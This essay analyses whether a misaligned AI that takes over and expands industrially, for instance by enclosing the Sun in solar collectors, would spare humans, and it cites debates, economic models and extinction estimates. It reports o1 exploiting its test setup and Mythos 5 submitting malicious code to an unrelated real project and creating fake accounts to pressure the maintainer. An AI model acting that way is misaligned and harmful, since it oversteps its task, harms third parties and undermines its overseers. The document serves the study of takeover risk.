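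Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument depends on at least one AI wanting everything. His first reason for expecting one is commercial. If a company built an AI that went into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies make money from AIs that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence.

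His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Testers gave it a computer-security puzzle, but the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the testers' setup and used it to launch a fresh copy of the program with instructions to print the answer. He also points to Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn without anything like human passion. Its tenacity comes with the search for winning positions, and a programmer would have to design an extra feature to make it let pawns go once the game is safely won.

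These examples show persistence, which is different from an unlimited appetite for resources. o1's task ended once it had the answer, and a second board wouldn't help Stockfish win. Yudkowsky uses more abstract arguments to get from persistence to unlimited appetite. He argues that training may leave an AI with a hundred different aims, and if a bit more energy would always help with even one of them, the AI would always have a use for more. Contentment may also be unstable, because an AI that wants only good-enough results could get them by building an ambitious successor, which might be the easiest course for a lazy AI.

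One objection is that many agents are content with less. Redwood Research allows that some AIs might not want a fast industrial expansion, perhaps because they dislike change, and plenty of people stop working once they have enough. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has offered those people the universe, so we can't infer much from their not having asked for it. That's fair, but for the same reason we can't assume they would take it. He also observes that humanity as a whole kept expanding while most individuals were happy to stay put, which is a better argument if there are many AIs than if there is one.

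Being content with limited resources would keep an AI from harming Earth only if it were content with very little. If it stopped after capturing a tenth of the Sun's output, with its collectors spread evenly inside Earth's orbit, it would also take a tenth of Earth's daylight. Even 1 percent of the Sun's output is about 200 billion times as much power as people use. An AI that stopped there might reasonably consider itself frugal, but with the same arrangement of collectors it would dim Earth as much as the 2015 shade ring would. So even a modest AI would have to care where it puts its collectors.

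### Christiano's reply

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano disputes that an AI is likely to have no concern at all for people, and says the argument should be about this. When sparing people takes only a billionth or a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for doing so outweighs the gain from taking a little more. He doesn't dispute that an AI with no concern for people would use up what they depend on.

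Whatever process gave people their preferences left them with many small ones. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he says human societies would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on not killing people they mostly don't care about, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

He expects the same of AI because training is a messy process too, and because people would be hard for an AI to overlook. They made it, it has dealt with them, and they looked like important actors in the world. In a longer exchange with Soares he added an argument about numbers. The more separate pieces an AI's preferences have, the likelier it is that at least a trillionth of them concern the wishes of weaker creatures. Training would hardly remove so faint a motive, since it almost never affects what the AI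 does. (For the same reason, developers couldn't easily tell whether it was there, or put it there on purpose.)

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from circumstances that AIs don't share. Our ancestors traded favours, lived among allies and relatives, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano finds this list more reassuring than Yudkowsky does. If many unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, kindness is less of a fluke than it seems, and other kinds of minds might become kind for different reasons. Today's models learn by imitating people, many of them kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind.

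Soares and Christiano are both generalising from one intelligent species, which isn't much evidence. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. But he conceded to Christiano that the argument had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people around and alter them instead of killing them. Christiano said he could see putting the chance that an AI would care slightly about people as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent.

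Christiano's argument seems stronger on this point, because we would need to know a lot about a mind to be sure that it entirely lacked a given motive. But as he says himself, when acting on a motive takes few resources, a weak hostile motive can influence an AI's actions as easily as a weak kind one. An AI that slightly disliked people, or slightly wanted to see Earth turned into one enormous data centre, could act on that too.

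### Two ways to care a little

If an AI could reach all 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate, and sparing Earth delayed it by a year, it would lose about three of them.

One kind of AI gives people a billionth of whatever it has, which comes to 20 galaxies. It gives up three of those to spare Earth, leaving 17 to use for people.

Another kind of AI doesn't set aside a share of its resources for each thing it cares about. It puts each block of resources to the use it values most. Suppose it values a galaxy put to its best use at 100 points and a living Earth at 297. The three galaxies it would have to give up to spare Earth are worth 300, so it doesn't spare Earth. This AI is hardly indifferent, since it values Earth at 99 percent of what the galaxies are worth, but it gives up none of them and would make the same choice every time.

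In symbols, let W be everything the AI can reach and c the fraction it loses by sparing Earth. An AI that gives people a fixed fraction f spares Earth if

f > c.

An AI that ranks uses, and values Earth at V, spares it if

V > c × W.

The AI's wealth does not affect the first condition, but greater wealth makes the second harder to meet, because a delay would lose the AI a fraction of everything it could have had. The table shows this for a ranking AI that values Earth as highly as one whole star put to its best use.

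| What the AI can reach | Loss from sparing Earth with a one-year delay | AI that gives people a billionth | AI that values Earth at one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun alone | Under a billionth of a star | Spares Earth | Spares Earth |
| A galaxy of 100 billion stars | About 20 stars | Spares Earth | Does not |
| 20 billion galaxies | About 300 billion stars | Spares Earth | Does not |

So the size of the universe makes the ranking AI more dangerous to people, even though it might seem comforting. The AI would leave people alone if it were confined to the solar system, but with so much beyond it to reach, the AI would lose too much by giving up a year.

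The commenter on the Redwood Research notes who objected that a single galaxy is extremely useful also argued that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that he would call this a slight preference, and that by slight caring he means the fixed share. He thinks people often behave that way, and that even fairly committed utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

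Under that definition, slight caring is nearly always enough, so the question is whether an AI would have it. Critics in the same discussion suspect that slight caring is a human quirk. People are bad at scaling their concern to the number at stake. In one well-known survey, they offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A superintelligence that ignored quantities in this way would do badly at many other things, so training might remove the habit.

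An agent can favour fixed shares without miscalculating. It may value its thousandth galaxy less than its first, and more intelligence wouldn't change that preference. Greenblatt says he isn't assuming this, only that an advanced AI's preferences may not be a simple sum over all the matter in the universe. Nobody has good evidence about that yet.

The same commenter also argued that an AI that would sometimes choose Earth in a snap decision might never do so through a long plan, because each step gives it another chance to prefer something else. If it favoured Earth one time in ten at each of ten independent steps, it would complete the plan about once in ten billion attempts. An AI that could commit itself at the start would avoid this problem, for instance by designing every collector to turn edge-on when it passed between Earth and the Sun.

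An AI's concern for people could also be a rule it follows rather than a value it weighs against others. One reader of Soares's essay suggested that an AI shaped by human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. It would not want to create people if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of existing people. Such an AI wouldn't compare Earth with three galaxies. People's survival would then depend on where it drew the boundary. If it drew the boundary around their bodies and homes, the rule wouldn't protect the sunlight they need.

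### Other claims on the same small budget

A slightly generous AI would care about other things besides people. Suppose it gives a millionth of its resources to all its minor causes together, and each uses as much as a one-year delay would. It could then support about 5,500 causes. If a million causes appeal to it equally, humanity's chance of being chosen is about half a percent. The other causes might include the AI's own predecessors, people who could exist but don't, and many things that nobody on Earth would recognise as a cause.

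People do have an advantage here because they already exist. The AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them, whereas it can neglect most merely possible beings without doing anything to anyone. Protecting people can also serve other causes, since a delay that saves Earth for them also saves it for whales and forests. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI that cared about animals as much as people would need more resources to protect people. That is true if the AI evacuates people, since it would have to shelter the animals too, but this makes leaving the whole planet alone more attractive by comparison.

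Something so minor is also hard to attend to. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of pursuing small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. In one sad example from conservation, biologists warned the Australian government that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat, was disappearing. In mid-2009 the government approved an attempt to breed the bats in captivity. When the team started trying to catch them that August, it could find only one and failed to catch it. Nobody has recorded the species since.

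Redwood thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly about people, know this about itself, and never get around to acting on it. That sounds right for a superintelligence, which would have far more attention to spare than a government department. Designing a gap is also a minor job for an AI already designing a swarm, but it has to be done early. An AI that remembered people only when Earth's fields lost sunlight would have to refit collectors already in orbit, and keeping people alive in the meantime could be a larger job than designing the gap would have been.

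### Caring about something other than people as they are

An AI's faint concern might be for something slightly different from people. Soares notes that humans who set out to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the landscape to their taste. An AI that preserved humanity this way might end up with an imitation, improved by the AI's own standards, which Soares doesn't count as survival. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to a person who wants a pet and settles for a plush toy.

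The AI might have other small motives that concern Earth but not its inhabitants. It could want the planet to be beautiful, free of cancer, or perfectly law-abiding, and an Earth with nobody on it would largely satisfy all three wishes.

Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking. If some creatures hate the help they are offered, a kind helper tries something else, and it doesn't need a deep theory of their interests to avoid murdering them. Soares replies that people's wishes are not very consistent. A powerful helper might grant one wish after another, each with people's consent, and produce an outcome they would have refused at the start. He also asks what an AI should do to satisfy a baby's preferences.

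Christiano's position looks stronger for sunlight, heat and air than it does in general. An AI can let daylight through without deciding what people really want, and people can remain as inconsistent as they are now. The difficulty returns if the AI wrecks the planet and looks after people in shelters or as digital copies. It would then have to choose nearly everything about their lives, so small errors in what it cares about would affect them throughout.

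### What people pay for

Humans have been in the position of the more powerful species. *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (McCarthy et al., 2012) estimated that moving every threatened bird species at least one step away from extinction on the Red List, the standard scale of extinction risk, would cost $0.875 to $1.23 billion a year for a decade. Governments and charities were providing about 12 percent of that. Including other threatened species raised the annual cost to between $3.41 and $4.76 billion, or about a twenty-thousandth of world economic output at the time.

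Both sides can use these numbers. The money people did spend on threatened birds was nearly two millionths of world output. If an AI gave up the same share of its resources for people, that would be about 9,000 times what it would lose from a one-year delay. Christiano makes this argument, and it is a strong one because most of the people who paid had never seen the birds.

Protecting each of the more than one thousand threatened bird species would have cost around $1 million a year, or about one part in 75 million of world output, and many received less than that. Yudkowsky's description of Arnault also fits how humanity treated any single obscure finch. The finch was one of a thousand birds competing for a small budget, and most people with money had never thought about protecting it.

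The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature* (2026) estimates that in 2023 the world spent about $220 billion on protecting and restoring nature, roughly a five-hundredth of world output, and $7.3 trillion on activities that damage it, more than thirty times as much. The larger sum goes into energy, farming, building and so on, and hardly any of it comes from people who want to harm wildlife. A society can donate generously to a cause and still ruin it through ordinary business. An AI might do the same if it set aside a budget for people but ran its industry separately.

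The best-known case of people paying to protect a commons is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the phase-out would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits would be more than a trillion dollars even if no other country acted. Rich countries have also given more than $4 billion to help poorer ones make the change.

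The CFC treaty succeeded, but those who paid for it were largely those at risk. Thinner ozone gives Americans skin cancer, and CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone everywhere, so even the money sent abroad protected the donors. A superintelligence doesn't need an ozone layer. The treaty is good evidence that powerful actors will protect a commons they depend on themselves, but little evidence that they will protect one that matters only to others.

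### Evidence from current AI models

There is some evidence about whether AI models refrain from causing harms they say they recognise, although no present system faces a choice like whether to enclose the Sun.

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

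Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 details stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With about four of these details, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

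In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 percent and 0 percent. The drop might be real progress, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra usually concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

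Holding back would have required Mythos 5 to abandon a promising route to its assigned goal, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do when kindness takes only a billionth of its resources. But it does suggest caution about judging an AI's concern for people by what it says in conversation. A model that gives the right answer about harming people may not take that answer into account while working on something else.

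### Putting odds on it

Christiano thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that if misaligned AIs took over, he would expect about half of all people to die, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion. The rest comes from AIs killing people to gain or keep power, and from AIs that want people dead or want to do something equally bad to them.

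His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then gives about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, racing each other, or negligent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a survival chance of nearly 70 percent. He raises this to about 75 percent because some AIs might care a great deal, and some might not want to expand quickly.

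In later comments he was more pessimistic. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at perhaps 35 percent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. He also estimated separately two reasons AIs might keep people alive. He saw a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He saw a 75 percent chance that outsiders, such as alien civilisations, would make it worth the AIs' while, provided that the AIs are open to such deals and nobody offers them more for a different outcome.

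A ten-billionth is a lower threshold than it may seem, because at Ord's rate it covers a delay of only about six and a half months. If sparing Earth took longer than that, an AI that only just met the threshold might put people in shelters and sacrifice the planet.

Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". In the same discussion, he puts the chance that an AI is slightly kind at roughly 50 percent, while one of his critics puts it at about 25 percent at most. He doubts that moderate disagreements about this probability should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be a disaster whichever estimate is right.

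His relative optimism depends heavily on the outsiders. If nobody pays, only the AI's own concern could protect people. Combining his 35 percent chance of enough concern with a 15 to 20 percent chance that slight motives fail anyway gives about a 70 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill most people.

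## Could people, or anyone else, pay for Earth's sunlight?

People might be able to pay for enough energy to stay alive, but probably not for a sunlit planet. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the sunlight Earth intercepts in a year would cost about 120 times the world's annual economic output. People could afford it if they owned a tiny share of the swarm, or if solar collectors became very cheap. Alien civilisations might be able to pay much more, but nobody knows whether they exist, and they might prefer stored copies of people to living ones.

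### Coase's bargain

Economists have a well-known argument that payment can solve problems like this one. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) pointed out that preventing a harm usually harms someone else. For example, stopping a factory's smoke protects the neighbours but hurts the factory's owner. If the two sides can bargain freely, they will agree on the arrangement that produces more value, whichever side the law favours.

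His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third animal would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable for damage, keeping that animal means paying the farmer $3. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have it gone, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the third animal only if it brings in more than $3. The law affects who ends up richer, but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

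This works only if the law is clear about who has the right, because nobody can sell a right before knowing whose it is. Bargaining also has to be practical. Coase acknowledges that finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it can take so much effort that no deal happens. Finally, the victim has to be able to pay. The farmer would pay to keep cattle away only if farming were still worthwhile after the payment.

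Sunlight in space meets all of these conditions poorly. Nobody owns it, so in practice whoever can put collectors there decides what happens to it. Eight billion people would have to agree on a payment, and each would get daylight whether or not they contributed. Governments could solve that problem by collecting taxes and bargaining for everyone, but they would still need a way to make a superintelligence keep its side of the deal. Even if they could enforce the deal, they might not have enough money to pay for the sunlight.

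### The chimney and the wall

Coase discusses *Bryant v. Lefever*, an English court case from the 1870s. Bryant's chimneys had worked properly for decades. In 1876 the neighbours rebuilt their house, raised a wall beside his chimneys and stacked timber on their roof. Air no longer circulated freely, so Bryant's house filled with smoke whenever he lit a fire.

A jury awarded Bryant £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. One judge held that Bryant was causing the trouble himself by lighting fires so close to the wall. He could stop lighting them, move his chimney or build it higher. He had no legal right to the air, so his neighbours were free to block it.

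In a later case, a pub won the right to ventilate its cellar through a neighbour's old well. The judge distinguished the air in that shaft from the air Bryant had needed, "the general current of air common to all mankind." Bryant had lost because the air he depended on belonged to nobody in particular.

Coase thought both sides had caused the smoke, since it took both the wall and the fires to produce it. Bryant could still have offered his neighbours money to take the wall down. People on Earth would be in his position if an AI built a swarm of solar collectors closer to the Sun. The collectors would never touch anyone on Earth, and a judge who reasoned as Bryant's did might tell people to move or live without daylight.

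Suppose that, unlike in the real case, Bryant would freeze to death without his fires, the wall is worth £100 to his neighbours, and he has only £50. If he has a right to the air, they need his consent to build, and he refuses their £100 because money is no use to him if he freezes. If they have the right to build, they turn down his £50 and build the wall, and he freezes.

Economists would call both outcomes efficient, even though Bryant lives in one and dies in the other, because in neither case could a further deal leave both sides better off. The rancher's case has the same outcome under either law because the farmer stands to lose only money. The most he would pay to avoid losing $3 is $3, and that is also the least he would accept as compensation. Someone whose life is at stake can't pay more than they have to save it, but they might not accept any sum to give it up. So if the polluter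 holds the right and the victim is poor, the efficient outcome can be the victim's death.

### What the sunlight would cost

Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ kilowatt-hours a year. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a low price for electricity today, a year of that sunlight would cost about $15 quadrillion ($15,000 trillion).

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projected in April that the world economy would produce $126.3 trillion in 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports that the IMF's October forecasts put the figure slightly above $128 trillion. The sunlight would therefore cost about 120 times world output. Each person's share of that cost would be $1.9 million a year, while output per person is about $16,000.

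The last column of the table shows the highest price people could pay if they spent all of world output on energy.

| What people buy | Kilowatt-hours a year | Cost at 1 cent each | Highest price they could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 7 × 10¹² | $70 billion | $18 |
| Electricity to grow that food under lamps | 7 × 10¹⁴ | $7 trillion | 18 cents |
| All the sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | $15 quadrillion | 0.008 cents |
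| All the light through a full-sized gap | 4.6 × 10²² | $460 quintillion | 0.0000003 cents |

Food energy alone would cost about $9 per person per year. The second row is more realistic because turning electricity into food involves large losses, and it uses the earlier assumption that 1 percent of the electricity ends up as food. Even then, people could feed themselves for 5 to 6 percent of world output, plus the cost of building the shelters. Over a wide range of energy prices, people could afford to survive but not to keep the planet alive. The last row applies only if the swarm's builders don't catch the light that passes through the gap and misses Earth.

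The price could also change during construction. While the swarm is unfinished, its builders can make up for the light they leave to Earth by putting extra collectors somewhere else. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, this would take about 19 million square kilometres of collectors. If people spent 1 percent of world output on them for 30 years, they could pay about $2 per square metre, and factories that copy themselves might well be able to build collectors that cheaply. Once the swarm enclosed the Sun, there would be no room for extra collectors, and the price of Earth's light would rise to whatever the energy was worth in its most valuable use. People would therefore get the best terms early on, which under the Mercury plan would be decades before they noticed any dimming.

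People could also pay if they owned part of the swarm. One part in 2.2 billion of its energy would cover the sunlight that Earth intercepts, whatever the price of energy, and one part in 73,000 would cover the full-sized gap. An AI that respected property might let shareholders keep that much. But the shareholders might be a small number of people, who would have to choose to spend their share of the energy on daylight for everybody. An AI that had seized power might not honour the shares.

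None of this would compensate an AI for the three or so galaxies it might lose by waiting a year. If it valued galaxies by how much it could do with them, nothing people could produce would make up for the loss.

### What could people sell?

World output is also a high estimate of what people could pay, because much of it comes from work that AIs might do better. An AI would have no use for dollars unless people were selling something it wanted.

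The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. MIRI's essay on the Sun, by Yudkowsky, illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and another 10 to make 15 buns. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50.

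Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so both gain if Sylvania sells hot dogs for two buns each. When Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at every task might still leave some work to them, because it had more valuable things to do with its time.

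Yudkowsky accepts the principle but replies that it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Suppose a person in a shelter can make $1 worth of goods a day alone, or earn $2 a day by trading with an AI. If electricity costs one cent per kilowatt-hour, growing a day's food under lamps costs $2.40, so the person still starves even though trade has doubled their income.

His example is horses. People could still send them to glue factories after cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the cost of its hay. The United States had around 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. He also points out that Europeans who reached the Americas didn't necessarily profit more by trading with the people there than by taking their land, which could be worth more to the newcomers than anything the inhabitants had to sell.

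Sunlight is like the land in that example. An AI would gain by leaving it to people only if it got more value from what they made with the sunlight than it could get by using the sunlight itself. The world economy produces about 0.008 cents' worth of goods and services per kilowatt-hour of sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 77 cents' worth per kilowatt-hour of energy that people use. An AI that got even a thousandth of those 77 cents from each kilowatt-hour of sunlight would get about nine times as much value from Earth's sunlight as people do now.

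People would also have to sell something the AI couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares the hope of paying for sunlight to planning to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might enjoy the Oreo, but he can buy one in any supermarket.

People might be able to offer an agreement not to fight, which no other supplier could. An AI that could win a war, but not without losses, would gain from such an agreement. It wouldn't give up more than it expected to lose by fighting, and that amount would shrink as it grew stronger. Much of the sunlight would be at stake only late in the expansion, when people had the least power to do damage. So they would need to make the deal early and find some way to hold the AI to it later.

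### A ruler who lives off taxes

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that even a greedy AI with no concern for people would probably leave them enough to live on. If an AI takes everything people have, they have no reason to produce more. A patient AI can gain more in the long run by taking only part of their output each year, as a sensible dictator would.

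In his model, people produce zinc and the AI wants it. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, and s what it gets in each later year from people who have lost the incentive to work. T is what it gets each year by taxing them moderately, and δ is how much it values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. The AI chooses taxes if

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs.

If S is 100, s is 2 and T is 20, the AI has to value next year's zinc at least 82 percent as much as this year's. Thompson thinks an AI would easily be that patient, because it has no natural lifespan. He argues that a patient AI would likewise keep pollution at a sustainable level to protect the people it taxes.

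Sunlight differs from zinc because the AI can use it without people. Let B be the value of the energy it would gain each year by taking Earth's sunlight. If it does that as well as taking all the zinc, it gets B every year on top, so it leaves people alone only if

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs + B.

If B is larger than T, the argument fails however patient the AI is. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, B would be about 120 times T even if the AI taxed away everything people now produce. The argument is more convincing for pollution that an AI could easily avoid, such as soot from a dirty engine, as long as the AI still wanted what people made.

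In another of his models, an AI has only one chance to take people's zinc, so people produce just enough for themselves, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. If it's too impatient to do that, it ignores people, and they survive on what they make. But being ignored is dangerous when people depend on a commons, because an AI that ignored them while it enclosed the Sun would leave them unable to grow even their own food.

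Thompson also describes people escaping a greedy AI by moving to the territory of a rival that takes less. That might lower their taxes, but moving elsewhere on Earth wouldn't restore the sunlight.

In his conclusion, he says that if an AI doesn't want anything people own but harms them as a side effect, they might be able to bribe it to stop, as in Coase's argument. He adds that the greater the damage, the more reason people have to find a way to pay. That's true, but having more reason to pay doesn't give people more to pay with, and even people facing extinction wouldn't have $15 quadrillion.

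Even where Thompson's argument works, it protects people only as a source of income. He says a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output in the long run. By the same reasoning, the AI would have little reason to provide for anyone too old or too ill to work.

### Payers from elsewhere

If people can't pay, richer aliens might pay for them. An AI that spread through the universe could eventually meet aliens, some of whom might reward it for having kept people alive. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously, along with a stranger one called acausal trade.

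Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who can never communicate or affect each other. Each works out what the other wants and acts accordingly, expecting the other to do the same. An AI might spare the people in its power because it predicts that, if AIs like it do so, some distant civilisation will use part of its own resources in ways the AI would like.

A powerful civilisation could also run many simulated worlds in which an AI has just taken over, and reward the AIs that spare people. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these worlds might spare people in case it was. This could work even on an AI that didn't accept the reasoning behind acausal trade, because it would expect an ordinary reward.

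The argument that outsiders might pay depends on the size of the universe. Most civilisations might have better uses for their resources, but a tiny fraction that cared could be enough. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about things like human survival. Even if aligning AI is very hard, some aliens may have been better at it than people. He guessed that his hope that AIs would care slightly about people rested about 60 percent on trade and 40 percent on the AIs' own kindness.

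Such a payer wouldn't have to be very generous. A civilisation with as many galaxies as the AI could compensate it for a year's delay with about one part in 5.5 billion of the civilisation's resources, if the AI valued the payment as much as the galaxies it lost. But there might be many worlds to rescue. If there were a thousand AI takeovers for every civilisation willing to pay, each payer would have to spend about one part in 5.5 million. This is still small, but if takeovers were common enough and payers rare enough, the total could exceed what the payers were willing to spend.

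The main objection is that the payers might want something other than living people. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes suggests that some aliens might take a zookeeper's or collector's interest in humans. They might prefer a perfect stored copy of humanity from the time of the takeover to descendants who had changed over millions of years. Others might be kind but put people in a pleasant zoo designed partly for the aliens' own purposes. To minds that advanced, people might seem more like trees than like dogs, something to care about without asking its opinion.

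The AI could also sell stored copies to collectors and to most kind aliens. If a buyer wanted a solar system with people living in it, the AI could build one later. It would lose only the buyers who insisted that the original Earth had survived. If the market worked this way, the AI could scan everyone, let Earth go dark and still collect most of the payments.

Greenblatt answers that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider about as bad as death. He expects most who pay for people's survival to do so because they care about what people want, and most people want to stay alive in their own bodies. Keeping people physically alive would also delay the AI about as long as copying them would. These points support keeping people in shelters more clearly than they support sparing Earth, because a payer who cares about human lives might not care where people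 live.

The commenter thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that trade would lead to people straightforwardly surviving. Greenblatt's 75 percent estimate is for something narrower. It assumes that the AI is open to such deals and that nobody bids higher, and these conditions could easily fail. An AI might reject acausal trade as a mistake, and an impatient one wouldn't care about a reward from aliens it might not meet for millions of years. Some outsiders might even pay for people to suffer, for instance to carry out a threat against someone who cares about those people.

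Timing is another difficulty. If sparing Earth meant slowing its industry, the AI would have to decide early in its expansion whether to do so. The commenter points out that it wouldn't yet have built the enormous computers it would need to work out who else existed and what they would offer in return. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that an AI would be capable enough to make such trades before its industry killed people. If it were still unsure by then, it could store copies of everyone until it knew more, and the copies wouldn't need Earth to have any sunlight.

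## What changes when several AIs share the same commons?

An AI that shares sunlight, heat and air with rivals has less reason to spare Earth than one that has them to itself. If it holds back for people's sake, the others can take what it leaves, and people may be hardly any better off. The AIs could agree to limit themselves, but they would probably choose limits that suit their machines, which can work on a much hotter planet than people can live on. There is more hope for sunlight, because leaving a gap for it to reach Earth would take so little from each AI that even one AI that cared about people might be able to pay the others to do it.

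### Pastures and villages

In a 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herdsmen who share a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the money from selling it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. So the herdsmen keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined, although they would all have done better by stopping earlier. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons.

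The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people often avoid depleting the resources they share. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises her work as showing that communities can sustain a shared resource by watching each other's use of it, punishing repeat offenders more heavily and making rules at several levels.

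Törbel's villagers were protecting grass that their own cows ate. Ostrom deliberately left out cases where the users do major harm to outsiders, and people on Earth could be such outsiders. A group of AIs could manage the Sun's light well for themselves and leave none for anyone else.

### A game with five AIs

Suppose five AIs run factories on Earth. One unit of heat is the amount that humanity's energy use releases today. On a cool planet, each unit of heat an AI releases comes with one unit of useful work. As Earth warms, cooling gets harder and all the machines do less useful work, until at 1,800 units of heat they can do none. The limit for people is 325 units, the earlier estimate of what would eventually warm Earth by 10 °C. The other figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

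If an AI releases h units and all five together release H, its output is

h × (1 − H ÷ 1,800).

An AI acting alone considers only the damage to its own machines. If the other four release G units between them, its output is highest when it releases (1,800 − G) ÷ 2 units. When all five follow that rule, each releases 300 units, for a total of 1,500. If they agree to maximize their combined output, they release a total of 900.

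| | Total heat | Eventual warming | Output of each AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI acts alone | 1,500 | 46 °C | 50 |
| The AIs agree among themselves | 900 | 28 °C | 90 |
| The limit for people | 325 | 10 °C | 53 |

(The warming figures assume 10 °C for every 325 units, which is very uncertain at such high temperatures.)

The agreement cuts the heat by 40 percent and raises the AIs' output by 80 percent, but it still allows nearly three times as much heat as people can survive. In this game, the AIs' total output is always highest at half the heat that would stop their machines, so their agreement would protect people only if the machines stopped working at 650 units or fewer, or about 20 °C of warming. Computer chips routinely run much hotter than that.

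Each of the five AIs does slightly better at the limit for people than with no agreement, so all five would sign a treaty that protected people if the only alternative were a free-for-all. But they could also agree on 900 units, and they have no reason to rule that out. The result also depends on the number of AIs. Two AIs would each produce 200 in a free-for-all and 133 at the limit for people, so they would prefer the free-for-all.

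A treaty that protected people would also be more tempting to break than the AIs' own agreement. If four AIs each kept to their share of 65 units, the fifth could raise its output from 53 to 329 by releasing 770 units, which would push the total to more than three times what people can survive. Under the AIs' own agreement, cheating would raise an AI's output only from 90 to 162.

Now suppose there is no treaty, but one AI cares so much about people that it shuts down all its factories. The other four each increase their heat from 300 units to 360, because their machines work better on a slightly cooler Earth. Total heat falls only from 1,500 units to 1,440, and Earth still ends up about 44 °C warmer.

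The game leaves out the option of moving factories into space, where most of their heat would miss Earth. This option could make an agreement much easier, as long as no AI fell behind its rivals by moving first.

### Who gives up the gap?

If collectors near the Sun turn edge-on whenever they would shade Earth, a complete swarm loses one part in 73,000 of its light. That averages seven minutes a year for each collector, but the loss depends on the tilt of the orbit. At Mercury's distance, a collector that orbits in exactly the same plane as Earth passes between Earth and the Sun about three times a year, for six and a half hours each time, and so loses about 21 hours a year. A collector whose orbit is at right angles to Earth's loses less than five minutes a year.

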